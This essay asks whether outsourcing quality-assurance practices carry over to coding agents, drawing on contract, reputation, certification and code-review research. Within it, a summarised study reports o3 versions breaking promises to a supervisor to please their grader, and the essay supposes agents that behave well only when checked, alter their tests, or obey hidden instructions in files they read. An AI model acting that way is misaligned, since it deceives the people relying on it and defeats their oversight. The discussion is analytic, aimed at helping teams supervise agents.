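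The language has no terms for payments or penalties. The closest it comes to a sanction is a possible extension in which software would switch to another agent when the current one misses its targets. Jouneaux and Cabot have only partly validated the quality measures behind the language. They say that agents today would ignore such an agreement because their protocols do not include it.

The research team's more basic problem is the one Xerox had. Response time is easy to measure, but the team would need to know the right answers already to compute accuracy, which is also on the list of measures.

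### Models that aim to please their grader

Training may still give an agent something like an incentive. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what users want, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what users want.

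To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other's, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

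The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's choices depended much more on what it took the grader's preferences to be, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The trend was similar for trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, models' choices increasingly favored the grader over users or leadership as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and leadership, the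 models' choices changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, training one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. A copy of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

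The figures for o3 show that a model's conduct can depend on what it believes will be rewarded, and that this dependence can grow during training. Reward resembles a contractual incentive in this respect, since a contractor who learns that the bonus is for speed and not for care behaves in much the same way. The figures do not measure how often a released model breaks promises, because released models also get safety training.

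But the client does not control this incentive. It did not choose the grader, usually cannot see what the grader rewarded, and gives the agent no reward when the work is done. It cannot easily change the agent's beliefs either. Højmark and colleagues used training to instil beliefs in their models because they expected a model to disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or to recognise them as a test and act accordingly. If the client writes "you will be graded on honesty" in its instructions, the agent may become more honest, or may only produce more of what it thinks an evaluator would like to see.

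The team is like a client whose vendor pays its programmers a bonus under rules the client has never read. The team can guess that the rules cover passing tests and finishing the task. They probably do not cover whether a timeout counts as a failure in this particular experiment, so the team has to check that itself.

### Who bears the loss

When a vendor's software fails, the customer can often withhold payment, demand repairs or claim damages up to a limit in the contract. Customers of AI providers generally have weaker remedies. Standard terms for AI services commonly supply the output "as is", make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap the provider's liability, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If a research team had paid $500 over that year and a wrong result wasted six months of work, such a cap would limit its claim to $500, and it would still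 have to show that the provider had broken the agreement. Some providers do promise to defend business customers against copyright claims.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can in some cases presume one.

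The directive would not help the research team. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or the loss of data used for professional purposes. It matters more to companies that sell software written by agents. If a firm sells a heart monitor and a fault in its code injures a patient, the firm is liable as the manufacturer, whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line. The firm cannot use a contract to exclude that liability towards the patient. It might try to recover the compensation from the AI provider, but the provider's liability cap would limit the amount.

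Most of the loss from an agent's mistake therefore stays with the firm that used the agent. Inside the firm, the engineer who merged the change is likely to be blamed. Employers usually absorb the cost of an honest mistake, but the engineer's standing or job may suffer. The engineer is also the last person who can stop the change and whose decision can be influenced by the consequences, so how the firm rewards engineers may matter more than anything in its contract with the provider.

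An order to double merged pull requests, like the one at the company that He and colleagues studied, is open to the same objection as a bonus for cost savings, because merges are easier to count than careful review. The research team could reward careful review instead, for instance by paying a colleague for each fault they find that changes a number in the paper. Paying for every fault would mostly produce complaints about style.

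## Trust built on reputation, certificates and past work

Clients check some suppliers less closely than others. In the offshore projects that Remus and Wiener compared, clients used lighter formal control where they trusted the supplier. Trust here means accepting a supplier's work with less checking because of evidence about the supplier, such as its reputation, certificates or past work. The rules that let ration inspectors skip some lots formalize this kind of trust.

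Trusting a supplier's competence means expecting that it can do the work well, while trusting its intentions means expecting that it will try to, even where nobody would notice if it didn't. A supplier can have either quality without the other, as when skilled programmers pad their bills or an honest firm takes on work it can't do. For a coding agent, "intentions" is shorthand for whatever its training and instructions lead it to aim for. The research team wants an agent competent enough to see that dropping the timeouts changes the result, and well-intentioned enough to report that it has dropped them.

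### Why a good name can keep a vendor honest

A vendor has a reason to protect its reputation if the work it expects to win later is worth more than what it could save by doing a bad job now. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, sets out a simple model of this by the economist Jean Tirole. In each period the client pays the vendor a price p. Good work costs the vendor G and bad work costs it nothing. The relationship ends for unrelated reasons with probability λ per period, and a client that receives bad work never pays again. The vendor does good work if

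(p − G) / λ ≥ p

The left side is the total profit the vendor can expect from always doing good work, and the right side is what it gets by cheating once. If p is $100, G is $60 and λ is 0.2, the vendor can expect $200 from good work and $100 from cheating.

This assumes that the client always notices bad work. Cheating saves the vendor $60 now and puts $160 of expected later profit at risk, so the vendor gains by cheating whenever the client has less than a 37.5% chance of noticing (60/160). Like a warranty, a reputation mainly protects the client against faults it would probably have found anyway.

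### Who gets the better contract

In *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, Banerjee and Duflo (2000) tested whether reputation affects the terms a vendor gets. They collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. Nobody knows how difficult such a program will be until the work begins, and if it runs late, each side can blame the other. A contract therefore gives the client limited protection against a vendor that is prone to overruns.

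In the model, a client can respond by refusing to hire the vendor again or by insisting on a fixed price. Under a fixed price, the vendor bears all the risk, including the risk that the client behaves badly, so good vendors prefer to bill for time and materials. Clients agree to this only if the vendor has a good reputation.

The model predicts time-and-materials terms for vendors that have worked for the client before or are its subsidiaries. It also predicts them for older firms, because a vendor that never wins repeat business eventually closes, so a firm's age alone gives a client some evidence of its quality. For example, if 50 good and 50 bad firms start out together, and 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones survive each year, about 36 good firms and 6 bad ones remain after three years. The share of bad firms has then fallen from 50% to about 15%.

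The results supported the model. Young firms were more likely to work for a fixed price, and firms with a repeat contract were more likely to bill for time and materials. Who paid for overruns after renegotiation also varied with characteristics that suggest a good reputation. These patterns remained after adjusting for differences between projects, clients and firms. Firm size alone seems unlikely to explain them, since a large, established firm can bear the risk of a fixed price more easily than a new one.

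It is less clear whether reputable vendors did better work. Olken's summary of the results marks none of the reputation measures as significantly related to the size of overruns. Reputable firms may have been no better at controlling costs, or concern for their reputation may have kept them careful under contracts that gave them little other reason to be. According to the record that Banerjee and Duflo deposited with the data, the information came from chief executives, senior staff or project managers, so it may not reflect what clients thought of the software.

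### When the client can watch, reputation matters less

In *An Empirical Study of Online Software Outsourcing*, Lin, Viswanathan and Agarwal (2010) found a different pattern in an online marketplace for small software jobs. The site had more than 250,000 developers and 120,000 buyers, and most jobs cost between $150 and $300. Developers submitted sealed bids, and buyers could choose any bid, whatever the price. After a job, the buyer and developer rated each other from 1 to 10, and the ratings appeared on their public profiles.

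Until September 2009, every job on the site had a fixed price. The site then introduced hourly contracts and software that took screenshots, webcam pictures and samples of keystrokes while the developer worked. A developer's rating was an important predictor of winning fixed-price jobs but had no significant effect on winning hourly ones.

Buyers on the marketplace could monitor the work and end the contract at any time, so hiring an unknown developer by the hour was a small risk. Lin and colleagues had expected reputation to matter less under hourly contracts for this reason. Banerjee and Duflo found that clients granted hourly terms to Indian firms with a good reputation, but those clients usually could not see how their vendors spent the hours, so this does not contradict the marketplace result.

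Working with an agent is more like the hourly jobs. The team can read the trajectory, stop the run and lose only a few dollars, so it can try an agent with no reputation. But monitoring helps only with problems the team would recognise, just as a screenshot would have shown whether a developer was working but not whether they had understood the job.

### What a certificate certifies

Vendors that aren't well known can pay for a certification audit instead of relying on their reputation. *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development* (Arora and Asundi, 1999) describes the two main certificates that Indian software firms sought in the 1990s. Both assess how a firm works, because the quality of a complex program is hard to measure directly. In Ouchi's terms, the auditor checks the vendor's behaviour instead of the client doing so.

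ISO 9001, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires a firm to define, document and follow its processes, and an outside auditor checks that it does. The standard does not prescribe the processes themselves. A manager at a large firm in Delhi pointed out that a certified firm could consistently produce low-quality software.

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) is specific to software and more demanding than ISO 9001. The Software Engineering Institute developed it for firms that wrote large systems for the US Department of Defense. At the second of its five levels, a firm tracks cost, schedule and functions well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project. Level three requires a documented development process for the whole organisation. Industry experts told Arora and Asundi that ISO 9001 corresponded roughly to level two. A firm's first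 ISO certificate lasted two years, after which the firm had to pass another audit, but the CMM had no provision for reassessment.

Arora and Asundi analysed data on 95 Indian software firms and interviewed more than 20 firms and 12 of their American clients. They concluded that ISO certification helped firms grow. They also found partial support for the idea that certified firms earned more for their size, which suggests that these firms charged higher prices. If clients pay more for better software, higher prices are consistent with certification improving quality.

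This evidence is indirect, because the study used revenue and employment and did not measure the software. Clients might also pay more because they believe in the certificate. An official of the Indian software industry's trade association said that many foreign companies asked for a list of the largest 20 to 25 firms plus every certified one, so certification could win a small firm business merely by putting it on the list. Most of the firms regarded certification as a marketing ploy, although some later adopted more systematic processes. Better firms may also be more likely to seek a certificate, a problem that Arora and Asundi recognise. Their study makes a reasonable case that certification helped firms grow, but a much weaker case that it improved their software.

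On the online marketplace, certificates did not even help developers win work. Developers could retake the online exams until they passed, so a certificate was weak evidence of skill, and buyers who ignored certificates were probably right to do so.

The nearest equivalents for agents are benchmarks and system cards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A system card is a provider's document describing a model's abilities and risks, and the tests used to assess them. Benchmarks improve on ISO 9001 by measuring results rather than paperwork. They also test the model that the client will use, whereas a certified vendor could still assign a recent graduate to the project.

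But a good score on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on SWE-Clar than on AgentSWE's creation tasks, so a client's opinion of the model would have depended heavily on which result it saw. System cards are also less independent than an auditor's report, because the provider usually writes its own, sometimes with results from outside testers. The research team can't learn from either kind of document how an agent treats timeouts in an experiment like theirs.

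### Experience with the same client

A vendor that has worked for a client before may also be better at the job. Ethiraj, Kale and colleagues (2005), in *Where Do Capabilities Come From and How Do They Matter*, examined six years of project records from a leading Indian software firm. They separated two sources of ability. One was knowledge of a client's business and routines, much of it unwritten, which staff picked up over repeated projects. The other was skill at managing projects, which the firm built by investing in training, systems and processes.

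Both mattered. Repeated work for the same client reduced project costs and increased the projects' contribution to the vendor's profit. Ethiraj and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that it can make sense for a vendor to take a first project at a small loss, because what it learns makes later projects cheaper. They measured the vendor's costs and profits, so the study does not show that clients received fewer defects. It also covers only one, very successful firm.

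Still, the German financial firm's experience supports the same conclusion, since its extra costs were lowest where the vendor's staff already knew its systems. For example, someone who has worked with a research group for two years knows that it always counts timeouts as failures, so the group can reasonably check that person's handling of timeouts less closely than a newcomer's.

An agent does not build up this familiarity from one session to the next. The knowledge has to go into the project's files, so most of what a vendor would have learned stays with the client. The team can give the same files to another company's agent, whereas a client that leaves its vendor loses what the vendor's staff knew. But somebody has to notice each lesson and write it down. After correcting how a program handles timeouts, for example, the team should add the rule to the project instructions and a matching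 test to the acceptance tests, because otherwise the correction won't make later programs any safer.

### Keeping a record for an agent

The team could also keep a record of how well an agent has done on each kind of task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) compiles such records for five agents from pull requests in the AIDev dataset up to August 2025. The table shows the share of pull requests that projects merged.

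| Agent | Pull requests | Documentation | Bug fixes | New features | Average over task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 92% | 82% | 81% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 74% | 68% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude | 459 | 75% | 57% | 57% | 66% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 71% | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 61% | 42% | 38% | 45% |

Every agent did better on documentation than on bug fixes or new features, although documentation was the best category only for Codex and Devin. A single score for each agent would hide these differences. For example, Devin's rate for documentation is higher than Claude's for bug fixes, even though Claude has the better average.

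Splitting a record by task soon leaves little data for each one. Claude's highest merge rate, 88%, was for changes to the build system, but it had submitted only eight, and projects merged seven. With so few submissions, its long-run rate could plausibly be anything from under 50% to nearly 100%.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. About 91% of the pull requests had no review comments, and for Codex it was 98%. Codex had the highest acceptance rate but the lowest share of commit messages that explained both what had changed and why, an average of 32% compared with Claude's 68%. The agents also worked on different projects and for different people. If one agent's users check its work before opening a pull request and another's open one immediately, the first agent will have a better record even if both write the same code.

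A more useful record would count faults found by careful checking, and the team would have to collect it itself. Even if the team has carefully checked 40 analysis changes and found no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a program with 20 analysis changes would have a 77% chance of containing at least one serious fault.

### New versions and identical copies

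The record may also lose its value as soon as the agent changes. The agents in the table have all changed since August 2025, and a new version can be better on average but worse at something the client relies on. Human vendors have a milder form of this problem when experienced staff leave. In the model Olken describes, a buyer with an established supplier may refuse a new one even if it charges nothing, because the newcomer might be dishonest. A team with a record of good work from one version of a model has a similar reason not to switch as soon as a cheaper one appears.

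The team can test a new version by giving it 20 old commissions whose faults the team already knows and seeing which faults come back. A vendor's client could rarely afford this, because the vendor would charge for redoing 20 projects, but an agent might do it in a day. The team first has to remove the finished code and its history so that the new version cannot copy the answers. It should also record which version did each piece of work, since several versions may share a product name.

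Copies of one model can also share a fault. If one programmer in ten habitually drops incomplete rows, a team that gets one analysis from each of ten programmers should expect about one to be wrong. If the team instead uses ten sessions of a single model, and there is a 10% chance that the model has this habit, the expected number of wrong analyses is still one, but there is a 90% chance that none is wrong and a 10% chance that all ten are. Real sessions vary more than this, because their instructions differ and a model's output is somewhat random.

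Ten sessions therefore provide less evidence than ten people would. If the team never thinks to check for dropped rows, the agent's long record of accepted work consists of the same mistake repeated. But a fault found in one session is a strong hint about where to look in all the others, so the team should check the model's earlier programs for it before commissioning the next.

### What reviewers want to see before they approve

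Reviewers seem to treat evidence from an agent differently from evidence from a person. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from what appears to be the same survey as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Practitioners answered matching questions about pull requests by human and AI authors. About 53% said they began with high or very high trust in the correctness of a human's code, compared with 16% for an AI's. Those who had reviewed more AI-authored changes trusted them only slightly more, if at all.

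Of the respondents, 78% said that a human author's track record influenced their initial trust. Only 32% said the same of an AI tool's reputation, while 58% considered the expertise of the person who prompted it. The questionnaire did not offer the agent's own track record as an option, so it is unclear how many would have chosen it.

The table shows what most often satisfied reviewers, and what they usually did when part of a change was probably right but they could not verify it in time.

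| | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the author, or from the prompter or description | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **If part of the change remains uncertain** | | |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
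| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Reviewers say they replace the evidence supplied with a change with evidence they produce themselves. This is sensible, because an agent can write the code, the tests and the explanation from the same mistaken assumption. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." About a fifth said they partly rewrite difficult logic in AI-authored changes to check it, roughly twice as many as said they do this for human-authored changes.

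In practice, survey respondents may not fully apply the stricter standards they reported. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more agent pull requests, with fewer comments, as they gained experience. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

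The survey also suggests that many reviewers look for a person to trust behind the agent. When the author was an AI, 29% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review, twice the share for human authors. A maintainer who receives an agent's change from a respected colleague can rely on that colleague's judgement. The research team cannot do this, because it prompted the agent itself, and no one will have worked through the critical cases unless someone on the team has.

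### Trust in a supplier's intentions

Reputation, certificates and experience are mostly evidence of competence, but some clients also have to consider that a supplier might deliberately plant harmful code. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the Defense Department's policies did not fully address this risk in weapons software written by foreign suppliers. US federal agencies can draw on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which includes background screening of developers, independent checks of their security testing, protection against tampering during delivery, and limits on what the installed software may do. A critical system still needs these precautions even when the supplier has a good record.

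The model in Olken's lecture helps explain why. It has honest sellers, who always supply good quality, dishonest ones, who never do, and strategic ones, who do whatever is most profitable. For example, a client might have 1,000 suppliers, of which 980 are honest, 10 always plant harmful code, and 10 plant it only when they expect no check. If the client checks every delivery for a year with a perfect test and drops any supplier that fails, the 10 that always plant harmful code are soon gone. The 10 strategic suppliers pass every check, so they still make up about 1% of those that remain, and the client has learned almost nothing about them from a year of clean deliveries.

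A bad supplier can even improve its record by doing harm. The contract programmer at Siemens repeatedly repaired the failure he had planted, and each repair presumably looked like good service.

An agent that behaved well only when it expected to be checked would do well on benchmarks, and its provider's system card would probably describe it favourably. Today's agents need not be secretly hostile for this to be a problem. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues trained kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed the grader would reward. An agent's record may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when its beliefs change.

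Checks that the supplier cannot predict make its record more informative, because the record then includes work the supplier did not know would be checked. The evidence still builds up slowly. If a supplier plants something harmful in one delivery in ten, and the client checks one in five and recognises half of the harmful code it checks, the client has a 1% chance of catching the supplier on each delivery. After 100 deliveries, the supplier would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. The client may recognise less than half if somebody has tried to hide the code. Harmful code can also stay inactive until a particular date or some other condition, so tests and months of normal use may not reveal it.

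A good record also doesn't protect an agent against instructions that an outsider hides in material it reads. An agent that has made 1,000 changes without fault may do damage on the next because of one sentence in a downloaded file. The team would have to judge the material as well as the agent.

Some precautions work whatever the supplier intends. The team can run the program without network access and on a copy of the raw data, so that it can't send the data away or destroy the original. The team can also make it harder for the analysis code to favour one hypothesis by replacing the names of the methods with "1" and "2" and tossing a coin after delivery to decide which is which. Code that always favours "1" would then help the team's preferred method only half the time, and running the analysis again with the labels swapped would reveal the bias.

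## Is outsourcing a good precedent for coding agents?

Eini ends *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* by advising programmers to dust off the playbook from the offshoring years. The reasoning behind such advice has three premises:

1. Clients of vendors and people who supervise agents both receive a lot of code without having seen anyone write it.
2. Certain practices kept the quality of outsourced software acceptable.
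3. Those practices worked because of features that agents share with vendors.

The quality assurance practices used for outsourced software should also work for coding agents if three things are true: clients in both cases receive code they did not see being written, the practices kept outsourced software acceptable, and they worked for reasons that apply to agents. Few people would dispute the first, since an agent's client could read the trajectory but rarely has the time. The other two are much less certain.

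### Whether outsourced software was worse

The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported a survey, a follow-up to one from 2003, in which 46% of respondents called their offshore team's work poor and another 14% called it "unusable or a setback to progress". These are opinions, and some respondents may have resented losing work to cheaper programmers. Yet 93% said their company planned to keep its vendor. That is weak evidence that the software was good, because the companies may have thought the price made up for the quality, or found it too expensive to leave.

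In offshore outsourcing, the programmers work far from the client and for a different company, and either could harm the software. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird et al., 2009) studied distance alone, using the Windows Vista operating system. Microsoft wrote Vista entirely in-house, with a few thousand developers in 59 buildings across Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers examined more than 3,000 of its binaries, the files of machine code that make up the system. They classed a binary as distributed if at least a quarter of the changes to it came from outside its main location, and counted each binary's failures in the six months after release.

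Binaries written across several regions had about 9% more failures than the others, but they also tended to have more developers. Once the researchers allowed for the number of developers, the difference was negligible. A binary written by 20 developers in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, had about as many failures as one written by 20 developers around the world. The distributed binaries were also about as complex as the rest, so managers had not kept the difficult work in one place.

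Other researchers later argued that the kinds of files in the Vista data had biased this result. *Distributed Development Considered Harmful?* (Kocaguneli, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2013) therefore repeated the comparison on Microsoft's Office 2010. It found a statistically significant difference, but one too small to matter in practice.

Working for the same company probably helped. Bird and colleagues point out that engineers at every site had equivalent pay and used the same tools, and that no site risked closure if another did better. Experienced staff had moved from Redmond to Hyderabad early in the project, and some engineers at different sites had the same manager. A vendor's programmers rarely share any of these conditions with the client's staff, and the researchers saw no reason to expect the same result from an outsourced project.

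Divisions within Microsoft seem to have mattered more than distance. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili found in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* that measures of the company's organisational structure significantly predicted which Vista binaries were prone to fail. Bird and colleagues concluded that a project whose developers were spread around the world but close together in the organisation would do better than one whose developers shared a location but belonged to several departments. A contract between two companies creates an even bigger division, which suggests, but does not show, that outsourcing could harm quality even where distance does not.

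Direct comparisons of offshore and domestic work do not settle the question. *A Comparative Analysis of Offshored and Onshored Software Development Projects* (Bagchi, Kirs and Udo, 2007) matched 57 offshore projects with 57 domestic ones of similar size and date, and found that the offshore projects took longer. But it compared time and effort, not errors, and the offshore group could include work that a company had sent to its own foreign office.

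*A Global Survey of Software Development Practices* (Cusumano, MacCormack and colleagues, 2003) included questions about defects. It covered 104 completed projects, including some by the Indian vendors Infosys, Tata and Patni. The first analysis wrongly treated missing answers as zeros. The table below shows the corrected medians, which eWeek later reported.

| Region | Projects | Used detailed designs | Used code reviews | Median defects per 100,000 lines in the first year |
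|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 27 | 85% | 74% | 2 |
| Europe and other | 22 | 68% | 82% | About 23 |
| India | 24 | 100% | 96% | About 26 |
| United States | 31 | 32% | 71% | 40 |

The Indian projects had fewer reported defects than the American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that offshore software was generally bad. But Cusumano and colleagues warn against using the figures to predict how future projects in each region will perform, because the projects differed in type, hardware, customers and required reliability. The sample was also not random, and well-managed projects may have been more likely to have the detailed records the survey asked for. Cusumano says in *The Puzzle of Japanese Software*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it is difficult to talk about the causes of the very low Japanese figure.

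CAST, which sells code analysis tools, has data on many more programs. Its *CRASH Report 2017* covers 2,200 applications and concludes that whether software is outsourced or built in-house has little effect on its overall health. But CAST measures structural quality, which its *CRASH Report 2014-2015* defines as the soundness of the architecture and coding, not whether the software does what the customer asked. A well-built program that drops every timeout could therefore score highly.

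### Whether the practices deserve the credit

Even if outsourced software was usually good enough, the quality assurance practices may not have been the reason. In the survey by Cusumano and colleagues, the Indian projects used detailed designs and code reviews the most but had about 13 times the defect rate of the Japanese projects. The survey therefore gives little support for these practices, though the projects varied too much for it to be evidence against reviews.

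Bird and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by Ramasubbu and Balan, who examined 42 projects over two years. Projects with more widely dispersed staff had lower productivity and quality, but quality management greatly reduced both effects. This is still a correlation, since managers who invest in quality management may also hire better programmers or refuse impossible deadlines.

Much of the research on controls and contracts has the same weakness, and some of it covers firms that had already succeeded. Poston and colleagues chose a client with a reputation for successful offshoring, and Ethiraj and colleagues studied one very successful vendor. If nearly every vendor held weekly progress meetings, nearly every successful vendor would hold them too, whether or not they helped. To learn whether the meetings helped, researchers would also have to study vendors that failed.

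The best evidence for any of the practices comes from experiments that did not involve outsourced code, such as the one with planted faults at Bosch. There is good evidence that some of the practices find faults in code, but much less that they kept outsourced software acceptable.

### How agents differ from vendors

The most obvious difference between coding agents and outsourced teams is speed. Bird and colleagues cite research at Lucent that found a change took an average of 5 days when one site worked on it and 12.7 days when several did, largely because the multi-site changes were bigger and involved more people. An agent can redo a 100-line change in minutes, so a client can freely reject its work, ask for two versions, or discard the code and start again from a better specification.

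But the queue for review grows as the agent works faster. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which estimated that autonomous agents increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Review cannot explain the whole gap, because people also spend time on testing, integration and deciding what to release.

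Suppose a vendor's programmer takes four hours to write each of the research team's 100 changes. A careful reader at McCann's pace needs about 66 minutes per change and easily keeps up. An agent that takes 15 minutes per change finishes all 100 in 25 hours, when the reader has read only 22. By the time the reader finishes pull request 12, which adds the function that reads the measured times, the agent has written more than 50 changes, many of which may use that function.

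The team can prevent this by making the agent wait, which costs almost nothing, whereas a vendor has to pay its programmers even when they are idle. The agent could also work on the plotting code until the team has approved pull request 12. The program would take longer to finish, though probably not as long as a vendor would need.

An agent may also remember nothing between tasks, so the team can decide what information each session gets. It can give an agent the analysis rules without revealing which method the team invented, whereas a programmer who has been told cannot forget it. The team can also test its instructions on ten fresh sessions, while few clients could have afforded to hire ten vendors for the same test. If three of the sessions drop the timeouts, the instructions probably need rewriting.

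The client can also question a vendor's staff, and they can object. A programmer who thinks that dropping timeouts will mislead readers can say so, raise it again the following week and refuse to put their name to the result. An agent can object too, but its objection may be one sentence in a long message, and it will not carry over to the next session unless someone writes it down. Vendors' staff did not always speak up, however, as managers at the German financial firm complained.

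Coding agents are easier to interrupt and correct than a vendor's programmers, who would not tolerate frequent interruptions for long. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns. That figure also suggests that the agents needed a lot of supervision, and only 44% of the code they produced in those sessions ended up in users' commits.

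Agents have no fees or jobs to lose, and copies of one model can share a fault. Outsourcing practices that rely on penalties, or on several suppliers making different mistakes, therefore need a separate justification when applied to agents. But no difference between agents and vendors undermines every practice, and some make agents easier to supervise.

### Compilers, whose output people stopped reading

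Like outsourcing, compilers are a precedent for accepting code that nobody has read in full. They translate code written by people into instructions a machine can run. Programmers wrote much of this machine code by hand until FORTRAN automated the translation in 1957. Ferris and Bonilla write that as it became less practical to check every generated instruction, people found other reasons for confidence. The table describes the methods they list.

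| Method | How it works | Work they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness proof | Someone proves mathematically that the translation preserves the meaning of the original code | 1967, for arithmetic expressions |
| Conformance suite | The compiler has to handle a standard set of test programs correctly | 1973 |
| Translation validation | A checker compares each translation with the original code | 1998 |
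| Verified compiler | A proof covers a realistic compiler | 2009 |
| Differential testing | Several compilers translate the same random programs, and people investigate any differences | 2011 |

Programmers relied on compilers for more than 50 years after FORTRAN before anyone proved a realistic one correct. This probably worked partly because many people used the same compiler. If it translated something wrongly, somebody was likely to notice, and one repair helped everyone. But an agent writes new code for each client, so nobody else will have tried the research team's program.

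Ferris and Bonilla themselves call the analogy limited. A compiler receives code with a defined meaning, whereas an agent has to infer what an incomplete request means. Agents also work in environments that change as they act, and they may alter the tests used to check them. Many agents are proprietary and hard to inspect. The first difference seems the most important. A compiler's output is correct if it does what the original code specifies, but the research team has no such specification to determine whether its timeouts count as failures.

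The compiler precedent fits best when the client already has an exact reference for the result. In the COBOL migration that Ullrich and colleagues describe, the team could run the old and new systems on the same inputs and investigate any differences. The same approach suits an agent that must make a function faster without changing its outputs. Translation validation is probably the best model among the methods in the table, because an agent that translates one file correctly may still get the next one wrong.

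Even a working original to copy may not capture everything the client wants. For example, some of the agents that copied Microsoft's table component matched its behaviour but left parts of the library unused.

The research team can use the compiler approach for small parts of its program once it has written exact rules. It could generate thousands of artificial trial records, including timeouts and missing values, and compare the success rates from the agent's code with those from a short calculation that a team member has checked by hand. Matching results would be a good reason to trust the arithmetic, but the team would still have to decide whether the rules were right.

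### Open-source maintainers, whose work arrives unasked

Open-source projects publish their code and often let anyone propose changes. The maintainers, who decide what goes in, may receive a pull request from a stranger for a feature that nobody wanted. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, cites research on popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but made less than 2% of the commits. Maintainers may therefore have to judge many people they know very little about.

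Unlike a client, an open-source maintainer hasn't ordered the work and can refuse it. Rahman and colleagues describe an unwritten bargain in which contributors make their changes easy to review and maintainers give their attention in return. An agent lets someone submit a plausible change without understanding it. The reviewer then has to work out what the change is for, test it and find someone to maintain it, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt".

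Some projects have responded with written rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, ranked by stars. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Projects have also become harder for outsiders to join. Another study they cite estimates that AI-generated contributions left the merge rate of one-time contributors about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Strict rules protect maintainers' time, but they may turn away newcomers who would have become regular contributors.

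This precedent fits changes written by agents that the recipient didn't ask for, whether they come from a stranger, another department or an agent that searches a company's code for things to improve. The recipient can reasonably ask that a change be small, come with a reason and have a named person who will answer questions about it, and can decline any change that doesn't meet these conditions. Someone who uses an agent to write a change for another person's project is both the agent's client, with a duty to check the work, and a stranger to the project's maintainer.

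Unlike maintainers, the research team needs the program, so if it rejects pull request 12, it still has to get the measured times another way. Maintainers also usually know the code around a change, while the team wrote none of it. The team can still refuse, as maintainers do, to review a change until its purpose is clear, since the agent can rewrite the description with very little effort.

### How far the argument holds

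Of the three precedents, outsourcing is the closest to the research team's situation, because the team has commissioned new work with an incomplete request and has to use the result. But the overall argument is weaker than Eini assumes, because there is little evidence that the practices kept outsourced software acceptable, and no single set of features explains why all of them worked.

A narrower argument, based on how a particular practice works and whether that depends on anything an agent lacks, is more convincing. A reader can find a fault in the code whoever wrote it. A warranty works because the vendor has to pay for repairs, so it doesn't help when the supplier has no money to lose. Even when a practice works for the same reason, the numbers may differ, because agents' faults may be easier or harder to see than the ones planted at Bosch.

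Clients of agents can check this more easily than clients of vendors could. The research team could plant 20 faults in a copy of its program, then look for ten of them with GitHub's ten-minute routine and the other ten by perspective-based reading. Suppose it found three with the routine and eight by perspective-based reading. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result would be suggestive but not conclusive. Planted faults may also differ from the ones an agent makes. Still, the team would learn more about reviewing its own agent's code from a few days of this work than from the defect rates of Indian and American projects in 2003.
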